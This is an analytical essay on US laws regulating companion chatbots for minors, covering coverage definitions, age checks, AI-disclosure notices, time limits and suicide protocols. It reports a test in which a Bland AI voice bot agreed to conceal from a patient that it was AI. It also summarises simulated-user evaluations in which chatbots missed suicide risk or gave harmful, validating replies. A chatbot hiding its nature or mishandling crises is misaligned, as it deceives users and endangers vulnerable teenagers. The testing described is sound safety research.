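These exemptions are narrower than they look. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, a law firm's analysis, stresses the word "only" in the first exemption. A shop's chatbot may lose its exemption if it also sympathises with a customer about her bad day, and a smart speaker might lose its exemption if it tells a 6-year-old a sad story about a lost dog.

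The late amendments suggest that the industry's objections had some effect, although the analysis does not record who asked for which exemption. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* reports that TechNet's Robert Boykin had told legislators the bill would cover Google's Gemini and perhaps education software. The industry wanted a narrower definition, but the definition did not change. Adam's Law later exempted colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

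Companies found some state legislatures more receptive in 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law Oregon had just passed. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots within another service, which could have excluded products from Meta and Google. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer questions about its role in the exemptions. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill.

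An exemption for chatbots inside other services has little to do with children's needs. A 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot inside a social media app is in much the same position as one who confides in a separate companion app. Her position may be worse if her friends use the same app and she opens it many times a day.

New York's S9051B passed despite what its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, called significant opposition from tech and business groups (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that companies might withdraw AI tutors, which would hurt students whose families can't afford private tutoring. The bill does exempt tools offered solely for customer service or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they can't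 respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

### Five products under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to five invented products. The romance app plays the user's boyfriend or girlfriend. The assistant answers questions on any subject and remembers past conversations. The tutor discusses only schoolwork. The game character is an innkeeper who talks only about the game. The toy is a bear that remembers a child's name and says it loves her. The table's answers are interpretations of the definitions, and a court could disagree with several of them.

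| Product | SB 243 and Adam's Law | GUARD Act as introduced | GUARD Act as reported | New York S9051B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory | Yes; it can meet social needs | Doubtful; it has many purposes | Probably, at least when users confide in it | Yes |
| Homework tutor | Probably not | No | Probably not, while it keeps to schoolwork | Probably; teaching may not count as "research or technical assistance" |
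| Video-game character | No; game exemption | Probably not; narrow purpose | Probably not; narrow purpose | Yes; no game exemption |
| Talking toy | Yes; too affectionate for the speaker exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York's S9051B prohibits, among other features, output suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is human or experiences human emotions. If the innkeeper in a game tells a 12-year-old player that he misses his brother, the operator has apparently broken the law. That result looks wrong, because children already meet invented people with feelings in books and films, and an innkeeper who can't talk about anything outside the game is unlikely to replace a friend.

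The result for the tutor is also uncertain. S9051B prohibits output implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure, and a tutor that calls itself "your maths teacher" would seem to do both. The company could drop the title and keep the lessons, so the Business Council's warning that tutors would be withdrawn is probably too strong. The risk of penalties might still discourage a small developer.

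General-purpose assistants are the hardest products to classify. Under the reported GUARD Act, an assistant that helps one teenager with chemistry might be a companion for another who tells it about her parents' divorce. The ban applies to the whole product, but the bill does not specify whether emotional conversations with some users would make the assistant a companion for everyone. If so, minors would lose the chemistry help too. If each conversation is classified separately, the operator learns that a minor is using a companion only after the minor has confided in it. The operator could avoid the problem by training the assistant to decline emotional conversations with minors, but the assistant might then turn away a distressed 15-year-old.

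The definitions correctly include the toy bear, but age checks designed for phones and websites don't suit it. A parent will usually set up the bear through an app on their own phone, so the account will show an adult's age. A company that sells a bear for 4-year-olds can't plausibly deny knowing that young children use it, but a law that relies mainly on account data could still classify the child as an adult.

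A product's behaviour is the best guide to whether it could displace a child's other relationships. A definition based on behaviour works well for duties that apply during a conversation, such as a prohibition on claiming to love the child, because the chatbot can follow them when the situation arises. It works badly for a ban, because the operator has to apply a ban before the first message. The capability test in SB 243 covers too many products, but operators can apply it in advance, and it would have covered the chatbot that Raine used.

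### When an operator knows that a user is a minor

SB 243's three duties toward minors apply only to a user that the operator "knows is a minor". This requirement of actual knowledge excludes users whose age the operator merely should have guessed, and it gives operators a reason not to ask users their age. Suppose a 14-year-old enters a false birth year and then asks the chatbot to help her prepare for an eighth-grade algebra test. The software has processed a strong clue to her age, but no employee has read it. SB 243 does not define "knows", so it's unclear whether the company knows she is a minor.

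Some of the 2026 state bills used similar conditions. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's protected only an "account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child using the product without an account. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such provisions a "technical loophole" in Transformer's report. The Chamber of Progress, by contrast, objected that Hawaii's wording could push companies to check ages or collect too much data about behaviour.

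The GUARD Act would require operators to check whether users are adults. On the day it took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Operators would also have to repeat the check periodically, although the bill doesn't specify how often.

Adam's Law lets operators avoid age checks by giving everyone the main protections meant for children, but this is unattractive for a product aimed at adults. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for children, including limits on memory and time, would apply to every user until the operator had actual knowledge that the person was not a child, so a 40-year-old who wanted her companion to remember last week's conversation would have to prove her age.

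The signed text does not postpone the repeal of SB 243's duties toward known minors, so those duties end six months before most of their replacements begin. The text sets no later starting date for the duty to determine age, so that duty appears to begin in January.

S9051B combines actual knowledge with an age check. An operator may offer the prohibited features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor and does not actually know otherwise. The check comes before the operator switches the features on, and actual knowledge matters if a 15-year-old passes the check and later mentions her age. The Business Council called these two conflicting standards, but they are compatible because they apply to different situations. An operator that doesn't want to check anyone can leave the features off.

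### How operators can find out a user's age

Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age, and the laws rely on several.

**Operating-system signals.** California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires the company that provides a phone's or computer's operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. An app then requests an age signal when the user downloads and launches it. As Eichen and Leong explain, the signal gives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

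The age signal can be wrong because nobody has to check a document. Users report their own age, according to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027*. The signal may still be more reliable than a birth date typed into a chatbot, because a parent often sets up a child's first phone and has less reason to lie. But a 14-year-old using her mother's old phone may appear as an adult. The GUARD Act would accept age information from an operating system only if it came from verified identification.

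The signal often doesn't work for chatbots in a web browser. Operators must then follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law, and the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would not allow them to rely on a self-reported age. California would therefore accept a self-reported age in the app but not on the website, even though a teenager can switch between them in seconds.

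**Face estimation.** Developers train a face-estimation system on photographs of people whose ages they know. The system estimates the user's age from a selfie, and the operator compares the estimate with a threshold. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such algorithms and found that even good ones were wrong by about three years on average. In comments to California's Department of Justice, EFF (2025) cites NIST results in which more than 40% of 17-year-olds passed as adults. EFF also argues that the systems consistently fail at estimating the ages of Black and Asian people. An operator can stop more teenagers by setting the threshold at 21 or 25, but more young adults will then fail the check.

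The 40% figure applies to the age that is hardest to classify. A system that can't tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds may still identify most 12-year-olds, so the figure is a serious objection to using face estimation to enforce a cutoff at exactly 18, but a weaker objection to using it to find younger children.

In a document check, the user photographs a driving licence or passport, and software tests whether it looks genuine and compares its picture with a selfie. This can establish an exact age, but some people have no suitable document and others can borrow one. The GUARD Act would also accept age information from a bank account or credit card if the bank had checked identification.

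Cryptographic proofs reveal less about the user. A trusted issuer, such as a state licensing agency, puts a signed digital credential on the user's phone. When a website checks the user's age, the phone proves that the credential is valid and that its holder is over 18, without sending a name or birth date. This protects privacy well if the user can get the credential.

Behaviour-based prediction software can also infer a user's age from the subjects they discuss, when their account is active, and the age they have given. OpenAI introduced this in ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults can correct a mistake by proving their age. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company must monitor them, and it has little data to work with when an account is new. Few error rates are public, so the method is hard to compare with the others.

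The California Attorney General proposes to accept only age assurance methods that companies can test and whose accuracy they can measure. New York's proposed rules for social media set minimum accuracy and minimum rates for detecting attempts to cheat, according to Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules clearest and smartest to emerge*. S9051B would rely on those rules once they take effect.

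### What the errors add up to

Age checks can mistake many adults for minors. In an invented example, a companion app has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are minors, and its age check is wrong about 10% of the people in each group. The check would misclassify about 90 of the 900 adults as minors.

The check correctly flags 90 of the 100 minors and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the 180 people flagged as minors are therefore adults, even though the check is right nine times out of ten.

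If the operator raises the threshold so that only 2% of minors pass but 30% of adults fail, the check misses 2 minors and misclassifies 270 adults. Adults then make up nearly three-quarters of the people flagged as minors. That share depends heavily on how many users are minors. With the original 10% error rates and only 10 minors among the 1,000 users, the check would correctly flag 9 minors and wrongly flag 99 adults.

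Most operators would let the flagged adults prove their age with a document. If one in five had no document or refused to show it, 18 of the 90 adults in the first case would remain misclassified, and 54 of the 270 in the second. Adam's Law would let an operator that admits minors give these adults the children's version of the product, while the GUARD Act would require it to refuse them. A high threshold is therefore easier to justify when misclassified adults lose some features than when they lose the whole service.

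### Privacy and access

To prove their age, users may have to attach their real names to conversations they expect to keep private. EFF argues that identity checks threaten anonymity and data security, and that many people will stop using a service rather than verify their identity. It also points out that millions of Americans lack current government identification, accounts at major banks or stable access to the digital systems that the GUARD Act relies on. The bill could also affect parents, and EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

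There is evidence for the security objection. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside company may have exposed images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age. A leak from a companion app could be worse if it linked users' identities to what they had told the chatbot about their marriages or depression.

EPIC (2026), also a privacy group, views the proposed California regulations more favourably. It considers them protective of both privacy and speech, and argues that children can get the law's protections without sacrificing users' constitutional rights. EPIC and EFF disagree partly about the design of age checks. A company that estimates age from a selfie and deletes the image immediately creates much less risk than one that stores passports.

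Several of the laws include privacy safeguards for age checks. Until New York's detailed rules take effect, S9051B requires operators to offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information collected immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. The GUARD Act would limit collection to what is necessary, require encryption and forbid sale of the data, but it would not require operators to offer an anonymous method.

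These replies answer much of the privacy objection if the operator actually deletes the data, which users can't easily verify. They answer less of the access objection. An adult without a passport or driving licence may be able to pass an age check with a selfie, but the people whose ages face estimation most often gets wrong will need documents more often than others. S9051B is the better model here, because an operator that can't establish someone's age can still offer them the rest of the product.

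### A single line at 18

A cutoff of 18 is familiar, matches the age of majority in most states, and is simple for operators to enforce, but it is a crude measure of maturity. A 17-year-old who will start college in a month gets the same legal protections as an 8-year-old and loses nearly all of them on her birthday.

Adam's Law has looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds than for younger children in two areas. Operators must let parents block a child under 16 from a companion chatbot altogether, but they don't have to offer this control for older teenagers. The rules on persistent conversational memory, the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones, also loosen at 16. An older teenager may return to a stored conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The law also appears to let operators with effective controls against the risks provide fuller memory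 by default to this age group.

Research supports the first of these distinctions more than the second. In the tests by Icenogle and colleagues, reasoning matured by about age 16, but restraint matured later. A 16-year-old can weigh a parent's objections and has a growing claim to some privacy, so it makes sense to limit the parent's power to block. Memory could make a chatbot more emotionally appealing, and resisting that appeal depends more on restraint than on calm reasoning. The case for relaxing the memory rule at 16 therefore depends on how well the required controls work.

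An earlier draft of Adam's Law included a risk assessment that would have covered "differential risks across age groups and developmental stages", according to a July 2026 analysis for the California Legislature. The signed law omits that wording. Operators must instead consider, among other harms, severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", and the law defines a child as anyone under 18. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely when a child logs off at bedtime might badly upset a reasonable 7-year-old but only annoy a reasonable 17-year-old.

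The signed law requires disclosures in age-appropriate language, which gives operators some reason to distinguish between younger and older children. California's age signal will make this easier by identifying whether a child is under 13, 13 to 15, or 16 to 17, though it can't separate a 7-year-old from a 12-year-old. A legislature could now write different rules for these three groups without asking operators to collect more information.

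## Notices that the chatbot is not human, and limits on time

SB 243 requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI, but it doesn't specify when or how often. Operators must also remind these users at least every three hours "for continuing companion chatbot interactions" to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must provide this reminder "by default", which suggests that someone can turn it off, but the law doesn't say who.

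Earlier versions of SB 243 covered more people. A July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature described a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that, but did not mention breaks. By 4 September, the bill required disclosure only to known minors and people who would otherwise be misled, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

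New York's first companion law still covers users of all ages. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must tell users at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not be given more than once a day. The law doesn't require a break reminder.

The GUARD Act would apply its notices to every AI chatbot, not just companions. The original bill required a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The version that the U.S. Senate committee reported in May 2026 requires that notice only at the start. It still requires the chatbot to disclose at "reasonably regular intervals" that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

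Under Adam's Law, from July 2027, an operator that admits minors must by default turn off their push notifications and limit their use to one hour in a "single continuous usage session" and two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these defaults. The chatbot must not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return frequently. The operator must also tell children, in language suited to them, that they are talking to AI, and repeat this "periodically during extended interactions".

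The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill didn't define "periodically" and treated every missed notice as a separate violation. The signed law drops the clause on separate violations but still sets no interval for the notices. The session limit partly settles the interval, because a child on the default settings can't chat for more than an hour at a time, and a notice shown hourly or less often would never appear during a session.

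### Where the three hours came from

The requirement to repeat the notice at least every three hours appeared in New York and California bills in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*, which summarizes the California bill as introduced on 30 January 2025, mentions only "regular notices". On 13 March, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) proposed a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours afterwards. An April analysis for the California Legislature shows that the 28 March version of SB 243 had the same schedule in very similar words. California may have copied New York, or both may have used a common model. Neither the New York bill nor the California staff's explanation of the notice gives a reason for choosing three hours.

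Three hours is a strange interval to choose given what the legislators knew. The July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature reported that the average Character.AI user spent around two hours a day on the service. A user who spent those two hours in one sitting would still stop an hour before the first reminder. A minority of users may chat for much longer than the average, and the figure covers adults as well as teenagers. But a rule that reaches only people who chat for three hours without stopping will miss most of those it is meant to protect.

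### Do users mistake the chatbot for a person?

The simplest argument for notices is that a child becomes attached to a chatbot because they mistake it for a person, so a notice that corrects the mistake also weakens the attachment.

Most teenagers probably don't mistake a chatbot for a human. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Sewell Setzer knew his companion was not a real person. Every conversation had a reminder above it that everything the characters said was made up, but he became attached anyway. In their July 2026 analysis of Adam's Law, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee quoted a paper in which Fraser and colleagues conclude that "cognitive awareness of artificiality does not preclude social or affective engagement".

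Some users need to be told that a chatbot is not human. A written notice doesn't help a toddler with a talking toy, but voice products can deceive adults too. The California staff's 2025 analysis describes a test in which *WIRED* set up a customer service bot from Bland AI to make a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot agreed to hide from the patient that it was AI. SB 243's general notice, which applies when a reasonable person would be misled, suits such cases well.

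### Does the mistake cause the attachment?

Believing that they are talking to a machine can make people more open. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had adults talk to an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer ran it and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and showed more sadness. In an experiment with 98 people, Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) found that confiding in a supposed chatbot had the same emotional benefits as confiding in a supposed person. A hidden person wrote the replies in both cases.

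Long-term users show the same pattern. Linnea Laestadius, Celeste Campos-Castillo and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Some users had become dependent on the chatbot and felt they had to attend to its needs, even though they were posting in a forum about an AI product. The study covered only people who chose to post, so it can't show how common this is.

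Other experiments suggest that a label does matter. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same kind of response as less empathic when they believed AI had written it.

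Believing that one is talking to a person therefore seems to add something to an emotional exchange. But these exchanges were brief, and the truth was new to the participants who learned it. A 15-year-old who has talked to a Replika companion for six months already knows what it is, so she learns nothing new from the notice.

### Does a notice help?

Assembly member Alex Bores argued that New York's notices interrupt the process by which users become attached to a chatbot. He told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that people can know they are talking to an AI and still "start to treat it like it is a human". Governor Hochul's announcement of the law, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, also lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". This is a better argument than saying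 that users mistake the chatbot for a human, because it fits the evidence that users know the truth and become attached anyway.

The closest evidence on whether interruptions would get chatbot users to stop comes from online gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a pop-up message that an operator showed to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Only about 1% of the sessions that reached the message ended there, though that was about nine times as many as had ended at that point before the operator introduced it. Chatbot users may respond differently, since a conversation has natural stopping points. Still, the result suggests that an occasional pop-up will stop few people who are absorbed in something.

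Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot is not human could do harm. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or tell the whole school, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen that attachment further. It could also distress someone who is isolated and feels that the chatbot is their only support. In extreme cases, they warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

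Their argument is plausible, but the paper is a commentary and reports no trial. The experiments on disclosure show that people open up to machines, but not that a reminder every few hours deepens attachment. The researchers would keep reminders, but want studies of when to send them and when to pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to find the best wording.

The wording of a notice could matter a lot. New York's March 2025 bill would have required operators to tell users, in bold capitals, that the companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". The final law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The rejected wording would probably have been more painful for a lonely 14-year-old to read. A message such as "You've been here a while. Is there someone you could talk to tomorrow?" might do more good than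 either, but it would need to be tested.

Notices sent on a fixed schedule appear regardless of what the user is discussing. The same notice might interrupt a teenager describing how her friends have dropped her or one asking about football scores. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the risk depends mostly on the subject of the conversation. Legislators could allow an operator to delay a notice during a distressing conversation, as long as the crisis protocol still applied.

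### Hours of use and wellbeing

Researchers have studied screen time for much longer than they have studied chatbots, and they have found mostly small associations with wellbeing. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Those who used digital technology more had slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association than technology use.

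Jean Twenge and colleagues (2020) objected that such averages combine very different activities and hide larger associations, particularly between social media and depression in girls. Averages can conceal a small group that is badly affected. But a larger correlation still wouldn't show whether the social media use or the depression came first, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

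What children do on the screen also matters. Taren Sanders and colleagues (2024) combined 102 meta-analyses covering almost two million participants. Screen use correlated with literacy at −0.14 overall, but at 0.15 when parents watched with their children. Social media use correlated with depression at 0.12. In a survey of more than 120,000 English 15-year-olds, Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2017) found that wellbeing peaked at moderate use and then declined. On weekdays, the decline began after about 1 hour 40 minutes of video games, but after 4 hours 17 minutes of other computer use.

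The strongest evidence for limits comes from a small Danish trial. Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 89 families, with 181 children, either to carry on as usual or to cut leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children who cut back had fewer behavioural and emotional difficulties, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. But the difficulties were rated by parents who knew which group they were in. Parents also cut their own screen time, so the children may have benefited from more of their parents' attention.

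Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 adults. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used voice or text, but not the amount of use, so the trial can't show that longer use caused these differences. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a two-hour limit, and they provide no direct evidence about children.

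None of this research identifies either one hour or two hours as a threshold for chatbots. The two-hour figure is familiar from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which long advised a daily maximum of two hours of entertainment media. In 2016, the academy dropped that number for school-age children and teenagers and recommended that each family make its own plan.

Even a well-chosen limit may not reduce use. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Children could also have avoided the limit by borrowing an adult's account, and children in California could do the same.

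### Two teenagers

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion app four times a day for 50 minutes each time, with long gaps in between, and a 16-year-old uses a general assistant for a history project for 70 minutes without a break. Both operators know their users' ages, and no parent has changed any settings.

| Rule | Four chats of 50 minutes | One school project of 70 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
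| SB 243 | AI disclosure; no break reminder if each chat restarts the clock | AI disclosure; no break reminder |
| New York's 2025 law | One notice, at the start of the first chat | One notice at the start, if the assistant counts as a companion |
| GUARD Act as introduced | No access | Three notices (at the start, 30 and 60 minutes), if the assistant is not a companion |
| GUARD Act as reported | No access | One notice at the start, if the assistant is not a companion |
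| Adam's Law | AI notices; access ends 20 minutes into the third chat | AI notices; interruption after 60 minutes |

SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours for "continuing" interactions, which most naturally means one unbroken conversation. The 15-year-old spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day with the app, but spread over separate chats, so the law may never require a reminder. If an operator instead added up the whole day's use, the reminder would appear 30 minutes into the fourth chat.

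Adam's Law affects her much more. She reaches the daily limit after two full chats and 20 minutes of a third, and loses 80 of her 200 minutes. But the limit covers only chatbots "under the operator's control", so she can continue on a competitor's app. She may not want to switch if she has built a relationship with a particular character.

The student with the history project has to stop ten minutes before he finishes. He has an hour left for the day, but the law doesn't define a session or say how long a break must last before a new session begins. An operator could let him back in after one minute or make him wait an hour. In the July 2026 analysis, the trade association TechNet gave the similar example of a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The signed law doesn't exempt homework from the limits.

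A third teenager talks to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes every night, tells it things she tells nobody else, and has stopped answering her friends' messages. The chatbot may be replacing her friends, even though she is well within every time limit.

### The case for limits anyway

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the limits. Prinstein's point that time with a chatbot is time away from people applies equally to sleep and schoolwork. Senator Padilla argued in an April 2026 analysis for the California Legislature that companions hold young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships". A limit can free part of the day whether or not the user's relationship with the chatbot is unhealthy. For the 15-year-old in the example, it would free 80 minutes, though she might spend them on another app.

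The strongest argument for time limits is that they protect sleep, but it supports closing the chatbot overnight instead. Ben Carter and colleagues (2016) combined 20 studies of more than 125,000 children and found that those who used devices at bedtime had about twice the odds of sleeping too little. Adam's Law limits how long a child can chat but not when. If the operator's day resets at midnight, a teenager who has saved her allowance for the evening can chat from 10 p.m. until 2 a.m. with short breaks. Closing the chatbot overnight by default would protect sleep more directly and rarely interfere with homework.

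Turning off push notifications is easier to justify than either time limit. The company sends them, and they can draw a child back to the chatbot when she is doing something else. In 2023, Common Sense Media tracked the phones of about 200 young people aged 11 to 17 and found that half received at least 237 notifications a day. Without the chatbot's notifications, she can still open the app whenever she wants. An earlier version of Adam's Law blocked notifications only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours. The signed version turns them all off by default, including useful ones such as a reminder to revise for a test, but a parent can turn them back on.

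Parents can adjust the settings, which answers much of the objection that one limit can't suit every child. They can allow three hours during exam week or reduce the limit to 20 minutes. Ambrose opposes time limits set by law but would give parents this control. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when parents do nothing. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control.

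Most parents probably won't change the default time limit. Snap's chief executive told senators in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the company's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If parents used chatbot controls at the same rate, almost every child would keep the default, whether that was no limit or a two-hour limit that also applied to schoolwork. Adam's Law requires operators to promote their parental controls, which may lead more parents to use them.

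The law doesn't provide for teenagers without a parent who can or will link an account. A 17-year-old in this position stays under the two-hour limit until she turns 18, however she uses the chatbot. The same seems true of an emancipated minor, whom a court may have allowed to live independently. The law excludes an emancipated minor's parents from its definition of "parent" but doesn't let the minor change the settings in their place.

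## Suicide and self-harm protocols

SB 243's central duty protects users of every age, so it applies even when an operator doesn't know that a user is a minor. Under the signed text from the California Legislature, a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

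From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The operator must say how many referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first report will cover 2026. It must also describe how it detects and responds to users' suicidal thoughts, and how it prohibits chatbot responses "about suicidal ideation or actions".

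An operator that took that prohibition literally would have its chatbot give a hotline number and then refuse to discuss suicide. Clinicians, by contrast, learn to ask directly whether a person is thinking about suicide and whether they are safe now. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. Adam's Law is better worded for minors because it targets statements that promote suicide or self-harm.

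SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Clinicians often use the Columbia scale, a fixed series of questions about suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish to be dead to a specific plan. Operators will more likely rely on software that classifies messages. They could reasonably call that software evidence-based if they had checked its results against clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, but the law doesn't expressly require that check or set a minimum accuracy.

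### What Adam's Law and Oregon add

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's protocol for all users and, from July 2027, adds duties for operators that allow minors. Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent helpline, or do both.

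An operator can therefore meet this duty by putting a call button on the screen, without contacting a parent. SB 243 already requires a referral to a crisis service, so the button mainly saves a distressed child the effort of dialling. That could still matter a good deal to a child who can barely ask for help.

If an operator knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, another provision requires it to notify a parent "if practicable" and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It's odd that telling a parent is optional while the danger is imminent and required only after serious harm.

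Unlike SB 243, Oregon's law covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the hotline number. According to Tobey and colleagues, operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides. Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law sets a standard rather than a rule, which makes sense while nobody knows the best response.

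### How chatbots respond in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly tested chatbots with invented users because it would be unethical to leave a suicidal teenager with an untested product. Their clearest finding is that companion apps do much worse than general assistants.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants before SB 243 took effect. A researcher posed as adolescents facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General assistants referred the user to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, while companion apps did so in 11%. The paediatricians considered 83% of the general assistants' responses clinically appropriate, compared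 with 22% of the companion apps' responses.

The gap persisted in 2026. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six users, including a teenage boy and girl. The simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the assistants. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those in which the user had a plan.

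The simulated users were Singaporean, and the companies may treat Californians differently, so these results don't prove a violation of SB 243. General assistants can be unsafe too. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs.

General assistants now respond reliably to explicit statements of suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts but gave no age. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply.

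The scripted user then refused help up to ten times, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. But chatbots that kept recommending help did not necessarily give good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject, while the Claude models kept asking about it but rarely recommended help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them. All 17 chatbots gave the referral that SB 243 requires. They differed most in how they responded when the user refused help, which the law does not address.

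Teenagers often hint at suicide instead of mentioning it. A 15-year-old might ask who would look after her dog if she weren't around. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to such hints. They expanded 106 scenarios written by clinicians into 983 versions. A language model then played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In half of the conversations, the chatbot was instructed that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

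These instructions reduced the overall failure rate from 43% to 25%, but the failure rate for indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, chatbots failed to check properly for injury and suicidal intent in about three-quarters of cases, with or without the instructions. A chatbot counted as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it, so these rates are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation. The researchers also tested the underlying models, and consumer apps may add safeguards of their own.

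Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they generate before replying. When this reasoning mentioned a risk but didn't include a plan for every necessary step, 58% of the replies failed, not much better than the 66% when it didn't mention the risk at all. When the reasoning mentioned a risk but put off a step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had already declined help.

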